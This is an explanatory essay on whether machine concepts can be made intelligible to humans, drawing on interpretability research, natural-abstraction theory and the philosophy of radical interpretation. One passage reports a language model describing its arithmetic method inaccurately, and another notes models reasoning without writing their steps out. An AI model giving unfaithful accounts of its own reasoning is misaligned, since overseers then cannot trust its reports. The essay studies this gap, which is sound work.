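# Are shared world constraints enough to make machine cognition intelligible to humans?

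## What would it take for a machine's cognition to be intelligible?

Most current artificial intelligence (AI) systems are neural networks, large webs of simple numerical units whose connections have adjustable strengths. Developers design a training process that adjusts the connections until the network does its task well, rather than writing the rules it follows. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that in almost all cases the developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain an AI system's behaviour from its internal workings.

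One reason for optimism about the field, apart from its tools, is that people and machines deal with the same world. That world contains stable objects and regular processes, and any system that has to predict things does better by picking up on them. No system has unlimited time, memory or data. If these shared world constraints push every capable system towards much the same concepts, people might be able to understand the inside of a machine even if its hardware is very unlike a brain. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what "understand" means, which is easier to settle once we know what there is inside a network to understand.

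### What is inside a network

A neural network takes in a word or picture as numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer is made up of neurons, and each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the previous layer. For a given input, a layer's activations form a long list of numbers, or vector, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) compares this representation to a snapshot of activity in one brain region at one moment.

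A vector is also an arrow in a space, here one with thousands of dimensions. Similar inputs tend to get arrows that point in similar directions. In a language model, the arrow for "dog" is fairly close to the ones for "pet", "bark" and "furry", and further from the one for "molasses".

A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as a text being about Texas or a picture containing a curve. A feature often corresponds to a direction in the space, and the further the vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the network represents the property. This definition is loose, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) admit in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

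A network would be easier to interpret if each neuron stood for one feature, but many seem to stand for several. A famous neuron in an early image network responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition: the network has more features to encode than neurons, so it spreads each feature over many neurons in overlapping patterns. Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI startup Goodfire that was much discussed in October 2026. Cammarata argues that the neuron was responding to a V shape common to cat faces and car fronts, and that most neurons in modern models can be understood individually.

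### How researchers look inside

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to detect one property. To find out whether a layer encodes cats, they record its activations for pictures with and without cats and train the probe to tell the two sets apart. If the probe does well, the layer contains the information, but the network may not use it. Such correlations are easy to find, as the philosopher David Chalmers stresses in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), so researchers also need to change the activations and see what happens to the behaviour. Chalmers's example is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. A probe could detect from the activations whether a black tile lay on square e4. When the researchers altered the activations so that the probe's reading switched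 to a white tile, the network began to make moves that suited a white tile there.

A sparse autoencoder can find features that researchers didn't think to look for, which a probe cannot. It is a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations from a much longer list of candidate features, only a few of which may be active at once. Researchers then label each candidate by looking at the inputs that activate it. These labels are guesses, so they also need to be tested by intervention.

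Lindsey and colleagues studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder with 30 million features. The model answered "Austin". The researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". These results show that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, though the researchers think that it also used a memorised shortcut.

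### Three levels of intelligibility

"Intelligible" can mean at least three things here.

The least demanding requirement is **similar structure**, which means that the machine groups or spaces the same inputs much as people do, or as another machine does. Individual activations in two different networks don't correspond, so researchers compare which inputs each network places close together, such as whether both put "cat" nearer to "dog" than to "jellyfish". Researchers can run this test without knowing what any particular activation stands for, which makes it easier to run but limits what it shows. Most such methods produce a single number, and as Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona point out in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025), that number gives no insight into what makes two networks alike.

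**Translation into human concepts** requires more. A researcher has to be able to identify which internal state represents Texas, for example. But identifying single concepts is of limited use. Chalmers notes that the concepts "kill" and "humans" would both be active in a system representing "Kill humans" and in one representing "Don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole proposition doesn't show whether the system holds it as a belief or as a goal. To be useful for safety, a translation would have to identify both the proposition and how the system holds it.

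Intelligibility can also mean having **an explanation that a person can follow and use**. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another goal such as controlling it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, similarly requires a mechanistic explanation to predict new cases and hold up under interventions, and does not count a probe alone as one. The Dallas example meets this standard on a small scale, since anyone who knew about the Texas step could have predicted "Sacramento". But it is one of Lindsey and colleagues' successes. Their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then showed only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

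A good deal of disagreement about how well people understand AI looks milder once these levels are apart. Cammarata estimates, from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90% of neuron responses have one main job. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. The first figure is mostly about translation, the second about explanation, and both could be roughly right. (Cammarata does expect the first to lead to the second. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch.)

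The levels also do not have to be reached in order. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. People would be unlikely to do the sum that way, and researchers recognised the method only in retrospect, but they could then follow it.

The opposite case, where structure is similar but there is no usable explanation, matters more for the hopeful argument. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about the same strings of binary digits. The answer to the easy question depended linearly on the digits, while the answer to the hard one was highly nonlinear. The network learned both perfectly, including on strings that were not in its training data. But in the layer just before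 the output, the easy question accounted for over 50% of the variation in the activations and the hard one for around 5%. The network looked very similar to one trained only on the easy question and very different from one trained only on the hard question.

Suppose a researcher has a complete explanation of the easy-only network and, trusting the similarity score, applies it to the other network. The explanation will account for one of that network's two answers but not the other. The score reflects the easy computation that both networks share, but it is a poor guide to what else the second network computes.

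Lampinen and colleagues add the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, a cryptographic method that lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate state looks like gibberish to anyone without the key, although the computation is perfectly systematic. It is therefore logically possible for a capable system to keep its concepts in an unreadable form. But homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and the researchers suggest that this may hint at a practical pressure towards simpler formats. If so, shared constraints do favour intelligibility, because limited time restricts how obscure a system's formats can be.

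### Understanding the output and understanding its cause

People can understand most of what a language model writes without understanding the computation that produced it. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum as about 92, while another determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schoolchildren learn this method, but it was not the one the researchers had found in the model. They suggest that the model learned to give explanations by imitating human ones and learned to add through a separate process, with nothing to make its explanations match its method.

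Newer models make the gap more pressing. Many of them write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading that text is an easy way to check on them. But Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Understanding may also be one-way or mutual. A biologist can understand a cell even though the cell understands nothing. When two people who start without a common language work one out, each can notice a misreading and correct it. Interpretability is one-way, more like the biologist's work, but it is easier in one respect. Chalmers points out that researchers can have near-full knowledge of the algorithmic facts about an AI system, which nobody has about a brain. Conversation with a language model can seem mutual even if people have hardly any grasp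 of the machine's own concepts, because a machine that handles human concepts very well could converse just as smoothly.

### The hopeful argument, step by step

With these distinctions in place, the argument from a shared world to an intelligible machine has four steps.

1. The world and limited resources favour certain concepts. Some ways of dividing things up predict more, at less cost, than others do.
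2. Different systems arrive at those concepts, in spite of differences in hardware, senses and training.
3. An outsider can tell which internal state is which concept.
4. People can grasp the result.

Any of these four conditions can fail while the others hold. Several sets of concepts might be equally economical ways to describe the world, in which case the shared pressures would not single one out. Or one set might be best, but a given system might never reach it. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that recognise elephants by the texture of their hide rather than their shape, and fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them.

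Identifying which parts correspond could fail even between two systems with exactly the same structure. A stranger can't always work out which dot is which town from a map that has all the distances right but no place names. Even if every part were labeled correctly, the whole might still be too big or too strange for a person to understand. Neural networks predict the structure of proteins from their sequence, which people cannot do unaided. Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia told Quanta Magazine, "You can't reduce a trillion-parameter system to simple explanations."

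The computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected humans to be able to understand even extraterrestrials. Phillip Isola's group at MIT defends a modern version of the second step, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, while the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a powerful machine's concepts to be alien. Others expect machines to be intelligible only while they learn from human data, which may not last. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that the next generation of AI agents will learn mostly from their own experience.

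## Why would minds facing the same world form the same concepts?

A shared world helps people understand machines only if it favours some concepts over others. Minsky (1985) made an early argument that it does in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*. He argued that humans and aliens should be able to converse, if the aliens want to, because all problem-solvers face limits on space, time and materials and so will think in similar ways. He called his arguments "very weak", but one of them is quite hard to refute.

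### Objects, goals and numbers

Minsky's "economics" argument is that a mind with limited resources can't treat every situation as new. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion (2 to the power of 50) subsets of features, and two scenes hardly ever match in all 50. A mind that stored scenes whole would rarely see the same thing twice, so it would learn little from experience. Grouping features into objects solves this problem because an object stays much the same while its surroundings change. Minsky made similar arguments for causes, which single out the few features worth acting on, and for goals, which a mind needs to manage its time.

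Minsky argued that perceiving everything at once, as a formless flow, would be too inefficient even for an alien. A mind that divides a scene into parts can apply all its machinery to each part in turn. If it instead stored scenes as something like holograms, it could check whether one picture contains another, but it would struggle to describe how the things in a picture are related.

This is a decent reason to expect any capable mind to think in terms of objects of some kind. They may not be the same objects as ours, since a mind might divide the scene in ways no human would recognise and still end up with stable, predictable parts. Minsky's other argument, "sparseness", partly addresses this problem. He claimed that for certain ideas, anything that does a similar job is either the same idea or vastly more complicated. If he is right, minds that try simple ideas first will all find the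 same ones.

Minsky's evidence came partly from an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow. They set out to list all possible Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape by following a finite table of rules. They began with the smallest tables and got through a few thousand. Some machines stopped, many erased their input, and most fell into a loop. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly made a string of symbols longer by one, which is a kind of counting. Minsky concluded that a machine that counted in a similar but different way must be so much more complicated that a brain would be unlikely to think of it first.

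The rest of his evidence came from arithmetic. If we remove the number 4 and leave everything else alone, counting goes 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and so on. If 2 + 2 is still the number after 3, it is now 5, which makes 5 an even number. Then 7 and 9 have to be even as well. Since 5 is now the fourth number, 5 + 5 has to be the eighth, which is 9. Once everything fits together, 5 has exactly the properties 4 used to have, 6 has those 5 used to have, and only the names have changed.

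Making two different numbers equal causes more trouble. If 139 equals 145, then 6 equals 0, and 4 + 5 has to equal 3. This is arithmetic on a clock with six hours. It is consistent, and mathematicians have uses for it, but a farmer who used it to add 5 sheep to a flock of 4 would get 3. So arithmetic, unlike English, has no slightly different alternative that works just as well for keeping track of things.

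The arithmetic example seems convincing. The search through Turing machines is weaker evidence, because lengthening a string is a very small part of arithmetic. Which processes are short also depends partly on the notation, and Minsky and Bobrow tried only one.

Minsky expected the argument to support Lincos, a language that the mathematician Hans Freudenthal built from elementary mathematics for talking to extraterrestrials, but he also recognised limits. He wrote that "at some point sparseness has to fail", because complicated things allow all kinds of variations. He warned that introspection is a poor guide to which ideas are simple. Standing on two feet, for example, feels easy but takes very complex machinery in the brain. He also conceded that both arguments might apply only to the earlier stages of mental evolution, when beings still care about survival and control of the physical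 world. The concerns of more advanced minds might be unintelligible to us, although we might still recognise how they keep account of time and space.

There is still good reason to expect a machine to share our concept of number, and some reason to expect it to share our concepts of objects, causes and goals. But these leave out nearly everything that interpretability researchers look for, such as "Texas", which is complicated and has many variations.

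### Information that survives at a distance

The natural abstraction hypothesis is more ambitious and covers ordinary things such as trees and water bottles. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, explains it in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). An abstraction here is a short summary of a thing that leaves out most of its detail. Wentworth hypothesizes that many different kinds of mind will converge on roughly the same abstractions, that these are mostly the ones humans use, and that they consist of the information about a thing that remains relevant far away from it.

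The introductory site AISafety.info gives the example of a wheel. An exact description of its atoms would take more than 10^26 numbers, but to know how the wheel will affect a car, you need only a few numbers describing things like its shape and how it turns. If you are going to throw a rock at someone, you need to know its hardness and weight but not its chemical composition.

Little information survives over a distance because, in our world, things directly affect only what is next to them. Any influence on something far away has to pass through many steps, and noise builds up on the way. In Wentworth's example of billiard balls, each collision roughly doubles any uncertainty about a ball's direction, so an error of a nanometre soon makes the positions unpredictable. But if the balls bounce perfectly, their total energy stays the same. According to what Wentworth calls the telephone theorem,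 the only information that stays relevant over very long distances is information that each step passes on almost perfectly. If that's right, any mind that wants to predict or influence distant things has the same few quantities to work with, however it is built.

Wentworth also appeals to how babies learn words. A baby can learn "apple" from one or two examples. But there are so many ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples that a learner with no prior preference among them would need something like 2 to the power of a million examples. So babies must start with a strong sense of which groupings are worth a word. I don't think anyone would dispute that, but this sense might come from the world, in which case a machine should share it, or from the brains babies inherit, in which case a machine might not.

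### When one mind's concept must be present in another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of the hypothesis into mathematics. A latent variable is something that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Take two observations, X₁ and X₂, typically of different places or times. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent "natural" if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation: once you know the latent, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. In symbols, with Λ for the latent,

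$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

The other condition is redundancy: you can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. Both conditions can hold approximately.

Suppose you toss a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and treat the first 500 tosses as X₁ and the last 500 as X₂. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, each half will usually contain between 330 and 370 heads. You can therefore usually estimate the bias from either half to within about four percentage points, so redundancy holds approximately. Mediation holds exactly, because once you know that the bias is 70%, the first 500 tosses don't help you predict the rest. The temperature of a gas works much the same way. You can measure it in any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, observing how molecules jostle in one chunk gives you almost no help in predicting how they jostle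 in a distant one.

Suppose the latent is the parity of a string of random bits, meaning whether the number of 1s is odd or even. If you see every bit but the last, the parity is still a 50/50 guess, so redundancy fails. Mediation also fails, because the bits are independent until you know the parity, and then you can work out the last bit from the others. Parity is a real property of the string, and engineers use it to catch errors in data, but a mind that saw only part of the string could not find it.

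Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both models make identical predictions about these observations, that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the data into X₁ and X₂, and that each of them has a latent that satisfies mediation. They place no other restrictions on Bob's latent. They prove that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural.

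In outline, the proof is that any information X₁ and X₂ share must pass through Bob's latent, because his latent accounts for everything that connects them. If Alice can work out her latent from either observation alone, it is part of that shared information, so Bob's latent must contain it. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself or X₂ itself as his latent. Alice's latent is therefore guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if she can work hers out from either observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

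If Alice is a person and Bob is a machine, this looks like very good news. However alien the machine's model of a gas may be, if it fully explains what distant chunks of the gas have in common, then the temperature is a function of that model. But this is a weak guarantee, because the function might be extremely hard to find or compute. Wentworth and Lorell also accept that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. Wentworth's earlier work has also been criticized, under the heading *Results don't discuss encoding/representation of abstractions*, for not being clearly closer to major experimental tests than it had been two years before.

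The assumption of identical predictions is a bigger problem, because people most need to understand the machines that predict things better than they do. Small failures of mediation and redundancy weaken the theorem only to a limited degree, but a reply in the online discussion of *Natural Latents* concedes that nobody has shown the same for small disagreements in prediction. A comment in the same discussion adds that people often care about things that typical sensor data don't determine. Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one requires a quantity that each observation determines with certainty, and the two observations must be independent once that quantity is known.

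The theorem is about whether translation is possible, and Wentworth and Lorell offer only an informal argument that minds will converge. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains the connection between two observations, so a system with little room to pass information along should tend to use it. It is also the largest summary that you can recover from either observation alone, so a system that can't rely on any single input should tend to track it. Both pressures are plausible, and Isola's group appeals to related ones for neural networks.

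Wentworth's theory is weakest on mathematical concepts, where Minsky's is strongest. Wentworth said in the AXRP interview that his framework, which was then all about probability, did not handle them at all. Together, the two approaches make a reasonable case that different minds would share concepts of numbers and of physical things with stable large-scale properties, but they do little to explain why those minds would share a concept like "marriage".

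### Does a capable agent need a model of the world?

All this assumes that a capable system models the world. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that a broad class of agents must do so. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had doubted this in 1991, proposing that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour could emerge without internal representations.

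Richens and colleagues consider an environment with a finite list of states, in which each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities. An agent counts as general if it does nearly as well as possible on every goal that strings together up to *n* subgoals. They show that you can recover the environment's probabilities just by giving such an agent goals and watching what it does.

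Suppose a robot has to press a button 100 times, and the button sometimes opens a door. The robot's first move commits it to the door opening either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. A competent robot picks whichever is likelier. When *k* is 10, it bets on more than *k*, and when *k* is 95, it bets on at most *k*. If it switches at around 70, the door must open on about 70% of presses, and you can learn this from the robot's choices without looking inside it.

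The error in an estimate of a probability *P* is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible performance. For an event with even odds, an agent that does at least 90% as well as possible on goals of depth 101 gives you the probability to within about 0.075. At depth 10,001 the error shrinks to about 0.0075. In a test on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even though their agent failed some goals completely.

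The result does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate outcome of their next action. Such an agent can act perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. The bound is also loose for very unlikely events, so even a good agent may be ignorant of them.

For the question of shared concepts, though, the main limitation is that the researcher chose the terms that describe the states and goals, such as "button", "door" and "open", before the experiment began. The theorem shows that the agent must know how likely one state is to lead to another, but it doesn't show that the agent internally divides the world into those states. Richens and colleagues say that they recover the environment's true dynamics rather than the agent's subjective model.

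*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state of the world. The goals still refer to the world's true states, however, and an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer to what the agent observes instead, the theorem no longer guarantees a world model. In a world where every state looks the same, an agent can achieve such goals perfectly while knowing nothing about the true states.

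A general agent has to know what leads to what, but it could hold that knowledge in many different vocabularies. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), different models may also represent different parts of the world, at different levels of abstraction, depending on what is useful. Minds will settle on the same vocabulary only if it takes fewer resources to use than the others, but the resources a vocabulary takes and its usefulness may vary from one mind to the next.

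### Different sensors, goals and scales

Harwood argues this point in *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Two systems could have the same goals and explore the same world, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white camera. The first might well form the concept "blue", and the second might not. Since their goals and world are the same, the difference must come from the cameras.

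Goals can have the same effect. Harwood describes a game in which a player moves a cursor over a grid of 36 pixels and flips them between black and white. One player scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. Another scores for making the outer rim white and the central square black. With unlimited memory, neither player needs any concepts, since a list of instructions for all 36 pixels is enough. But if both have to keep their programs short, the first will probably end up with the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second with "rim" and "middle". Harwood concludes that minds converge only if they have similar sensors, environments, constraints and goals. With enough conditions like these, the hypothesis comes close to saying that identical systems have identical concepts.

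One defender argued in a comment on the essay that sensors don't have to be similar, but that the more they differ, the more capable the systems must be before they converge. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts once science had advanced far enough. Similarly, the black-and-white system could detect blue by holding a coloured filter in front of its lens, if it had a filter and a reason to try. On this view, the environment contains a definite set of natural abstractions. Weak or specialised systems use only some of them, while a fully general system needs nearly all. It could in principle manage without them, for instance by simulating everything at the quantum level, but this would take exponentially more computation.

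Another commenter suggested putting both of Harwood's players on the same board. Each would then have to predict the other's moves, so the first player would have a reason to learn "rim" and "middle" after all.

These are good replies, but they turn the hypothesis into a claim about which concepts very general systems will eventually have, while people trying to interpret a particular network need to know which concepts it has now. They also make the hypothesis harder to test, since a defender can blame any failure to converge on a lack of capability. The defender does say it would count against the hypothesis if general-purpose systems failed to converge because their goals or constraints differed.

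Physics provides a different objection, which applies even to temperature, the defenders' favourite example. Physicists get from molecules to quantities such as entropy by coarse-graining, which means dividing the possible microscopic states of a gas into cells and ignoring the differences within each cell. The laws of motion don't determine the size of the cells. In classical mechanics, the entropy of the exact probability distribution over states never changes. It increases only after coarse-graining, so the familiar rise in entropy depends on a choice about the level of description.

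Which concepts are useful also depends on scale. A being that dealt with one molecule at a time could predict little from the temperature of the room. Someone designing spectacles can treat light as rays, but someone studying very fine patterns needs to treat it as waves. Ray theory predicts infinite brightness where rays bunch together, such as along the bright curve at the bottom of a sunlit cup, and wave theory is needed to get a finite answer. More data or more intelligence might not merge all these descriptions into a single set of concepts that suited every purpose.

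The choice of coarse-graining isn't arbitrary. You could sort the states of a gas by whether the number of molecules in the left half of the box is odd or even, but this would predict almost nothing. Temperature predicts a great deal for anyone who handles gas in large quantities. For a given scale and purpose, there seem to be few good options, but the world doesn't determine the scale or the purpose. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem has the same gap, since it applies only once Alice and Bob agree on how to divide up the data.

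Wentworth says it is more useful to think of a whale as a fish if you are interested in its body shape, and as a mammal if you are interested in its metabolism or genome. He regards the two categories as overlapping clusters of real similarities. That seems right, but which category a system uses will depend on what it is trying to find out. Today's networks mostly learn from text and pictures that people made, so they have inherited much of our scale and many of our purposes. A system that learned from protein structures or market movements might not share them.

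### Unfamiliar concepts that people could still use

Defenders can grant nearly all of this and still hope for intelligibility, because people may be able to learn the concepts they lack. Someone who has always lived on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but will learn it within minutes of seeing some. If natural abstractions are separate and well spaced, as defenders believe, a few examples should be enough to show which one you mean.

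Honeybees are a harder case. They dance to tell each other where to find flowers, a code humans have no use for in ordinary life. A defender can count it as a success that people worked out the code, but Harwood replies that this took years of study by people who specifically wanted to understand bees. Both points seem fair. The dance shows that people can acquire a concept from a very different kind of mind, but also that sharing a world with that mind doesn't make the concept obvious.

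AISafety.info draws the most hopeful conclusion, that if the hypothesis is true, even a very powerful AI will think in terms humans can understand. It also acknowledges that the hypothesis has no agreed technical definition and that there are no data on systems that are superhuman across the board. Natural latents could also be too large for people to use easily, because their definition doesn't limit how many numbers they contain. Temperature is a single number and a wheel can be described with a handful, which is a large part of why people find them easy to use. The smallest summary that explains how one half of an economy moves with the other might contain millions of numbers, and a machine could still use it.

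## Does a shared world let an interpreter start from nothing?

Even if a machine shares our concepts, its internal states don't come with labels, so someone has to work out which state stands for what. Philosophers have studied a purer form of this problem since 1960, with people in place of machines. An interpreter meets someone who speaks an unknown language, and has no dictionary, no bilingual guide, and no knowledge of what the speaker means or believes. They share only the world around them. Philosophers call the task of working out the speaker's meanings and beliefs radical interpretation.

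### Quine's field linguist

The philosopher W. V. Quine agreed with John Dewey that meaning is "primarily a property of behavior", so he gave his interpreter only behaviour to go on. He imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider had learned. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

The linguist can't test the guess just by listening. Suppose the language has one-word sentences for "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". The speaker will volunteer only one of them at a time, so someone who says "Rabbit" doesn't reveal that they would also have agreed to "Animal". The linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and note the answers, which requires knowing the words for "yes" and "no". To identify those words, Quine suggested repeating the speaker's remarks back to them, since the usual reply is probably "yes".

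A shared world lets the linguist learn a good deal about the speaker's language. The linguist can test by observation whether the speaker agrees to "Gavagai" in the same circumstances where the linguist would agree to "Rabbit". The linguist can also find the word for "not", because it turns sentences the speaker accepts into ones the speaker rejects, and vice versa. If a translation implies that people sincerely accept "p and not p", the translation is probably wrong.

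The difficulty begins with translating the individual words in a sentence. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit and a rabbit stage, a brief slice of a rabbit's life. "Gavagai" might apply to any of these, and pointing doesn't help, since you can't point to a rabbit without also pointing to its parts and its current stage. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as the one a minute ago, but that requires knowing which expression means "the same". A "yes" suggests that gavagais are rabbits if the linguist translates some expression as "is the same as", but rabbit stages if the linguist translates it as "is a stage of the same animal as". The linguist can make either translation work by adjusting the translation of other words.

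Quine concluded that people could write rival translation manuals that fit everything speakers say or would say, but that contradict each other on countless sentences. This is the indeterminacy of translation. He reasoned that if meaning is a matter of behaviour and both manuals fit all possible behaviour, there is no fact, even an undiscoverable one, about which manual is right.

Quine never produced two complete rival translation manuals, and he admitted that writing a second one would mean redoing the whole translation. The rabbit example is also fairly harmless, because a trader using the rabbit-stage manual would make the same bargains as one using the ordinary manual. Quine accepted that real linguists assume a short word stands for a whole, conspicuous object, but he treated this as a practical rule, not a law about speech. Minsky gives the rule some support by arguing that limited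 minds need stable objects, though not necessarily the same ones.

### Solving for belief and meaning together

Quine's linguist mostly asks about things in plain view, where the speaker is unlikely to be mistaken. But what people say generally depends on what they believe as well as on what their words mean. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, gives the example of a friend who watches a ketch sail by and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two boats differ in where the smaller mast stands. The friend may have misjudged the mast's position, or may have seen it correctly and use "yawl" for what others call a ketch. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more likely.

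A radical interpreter can't work out what a speaker's words mean without knowing the speaker's beliefs, and can't identify detailed beliefs without understanding the words. Davidson's solution is to hold belief roughly fixed. Under his principle of charity, the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right and rational by the interpreter's own standards, and then matches each sentence to the conditions in which the speaker accepts it. Davidson thought charity was "forced on us", because we couldn't identify a disagreement without a background of agreement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into coherence (the speaker's beliefs should fit together) and correspondence (they should mostly match the facts as the interpreter sees them).

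Ellis's *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains that Davidson's interpreter starts with sentences about things that both people can observe, and takes them to be about whatever in the surroundings causes the speaker to accept them. But every belief has many causes. The causes of a belief about a rabbit include the rabbit, the light reflected from it and the activity in the speaker's eyes. Davidson thought that triangulation, in which the speaker and an interpreter respond to the same thing, picks out the rabbit. The interpreter then builds on these sentences to interpret others about things nobody can see, and attributes a mistake only when perfect agreement would make the speaker's behaviour irrational.

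The same method can go wrong with a machine, such as an image model that recognises elephants by their skin. A charitable interpreter who shows it ordinary photographs will find a state that responds to elephants and will label it "elephant", because the interpreter notices the elephants rather than their skin. Only an odd picture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, would expose the mistake.

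Philosophers still disagree about whether interpretation needs this much charity. *Charity Goes Deep* (2025) defends the view that it does. McGinn, in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues that if charity were built into interpretation, doubts about the external world could not arise, which he finds absurd. Bueno (2005), in *Davidson and Skepticism*, also denies that Davidson's view answers the sceptic. McGinn would have the interpreter first work out what the speaker perceives, and only then assign beliefs and meanings. This method suits machines because engineers know exactly what a camera records. For example, an interpreter who knew that a robot had a black-and-white camera would not start by crediting it with beliefs about colour.

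*Meaning, Truth and Interpretation* argues that the radical interpreter can't succeed, because the permitted evidence is too limited. Ellis objects instead that Davidson assumes from the start that minds are the kind of thing an interpreter can understand, and that the little support he gives for this comes from considerations about interpretation. Charity may well be the best policy for understanding a speaker, but the fact that interpretation would fail without agreement doesn't show that the agreement exists. If charity is indispensable, any machine we can interpret must mostly agree with us, but this doesn't establish how many machines we can interpret.

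### Could a way of thinking be untranslatable?

Davidson argued, more boldly, that we can't make sense of a conceptual scheme (a system of categories for describing the world) that is completely untranslatable into our own. If he is right, the fear that a machine might think in wholly alien terms has no content.

He began by tying schemes to languages, so that two people have different schemes only if neither of their languages can be translated into the other. He then asked what would make an untranslatable activity count as a language. One common answer is that a language organises the world. You can organise only something that has parts. You can arrange the shoes and shirts in a closet, but you would be baffled if someone told you to leave those alone and arrange the closet itself. So a language that organises the world must pick out things in it. We can make sense of this only if we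 can pick out those things too, in which case we share a good deal with the language's speakers.

The other common answer is that a language fits experience. Davidson replied that a theory that fits all possible evidence is true, so an alien scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable. To rule this out, he appealed to the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to produce a statement for each of its sentences, such as: "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half translates the German sentence into English. Davidson inferred that we don't understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation. If so, we can't make sense of a scheme that is true but untranslatable.

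Davidson allowed that translation can also fail in part, but he thought we could recognise a partial failure only against a background of successful translation. Even then, he argued, no evidence would force us to say that the other person has different concepts rather than different beliefs. He didn't conclude that everyone shares one conceptual scheme, because if it makes no sense to say that schemes differ, he wrote, it makes no sense to say that they are the same.

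The step from Tarski is the weakest. Tarski's requirement is a test for theories of truth stated in a language we know, and it does not show that a sentence can be true only if we can translate it. Thomas Nagel pressed this point by imagining people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They talk and reason, but they will never understand general relativity. If one of them became a philosopher and repeated Davidson's argument, he would wrongly conclude that there are no truths beyond those he and his friends could express. We might be in his position relative to some other mind. McGinn has similarly argued that every kind of mind cannot grasp some concepts, just as a monkey presumably cannot grasp the concept of an electron.

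Davidson considered a chain of translators in which we could translate Saturnian and the Saturnians could translate Plutonian, but we could not translate Plutonian ourselves. He answered that if the Saturnians seemed to tell us that they were translating, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them. This isn't very convincing. If our translations of Saturnian had worked well for years, we would have good reason to trust them on this subject too.

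There may be obstacles other than limited intelligence. Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it. On one reading, the lion's sentences might be simple, but we share too little of its way of life to see their point. Matti Eklund's book *Alien Structure* raises the possibility of languages that differ from ours in basic structure as well as vocabulary, for instance because they don't describe the world by naming things and saying what they are like. Quine had already called the notion of a term provincial to our culture. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues, with counterexamples from Davidson's own work, that there could be alternative schemes even if every language were translatable.

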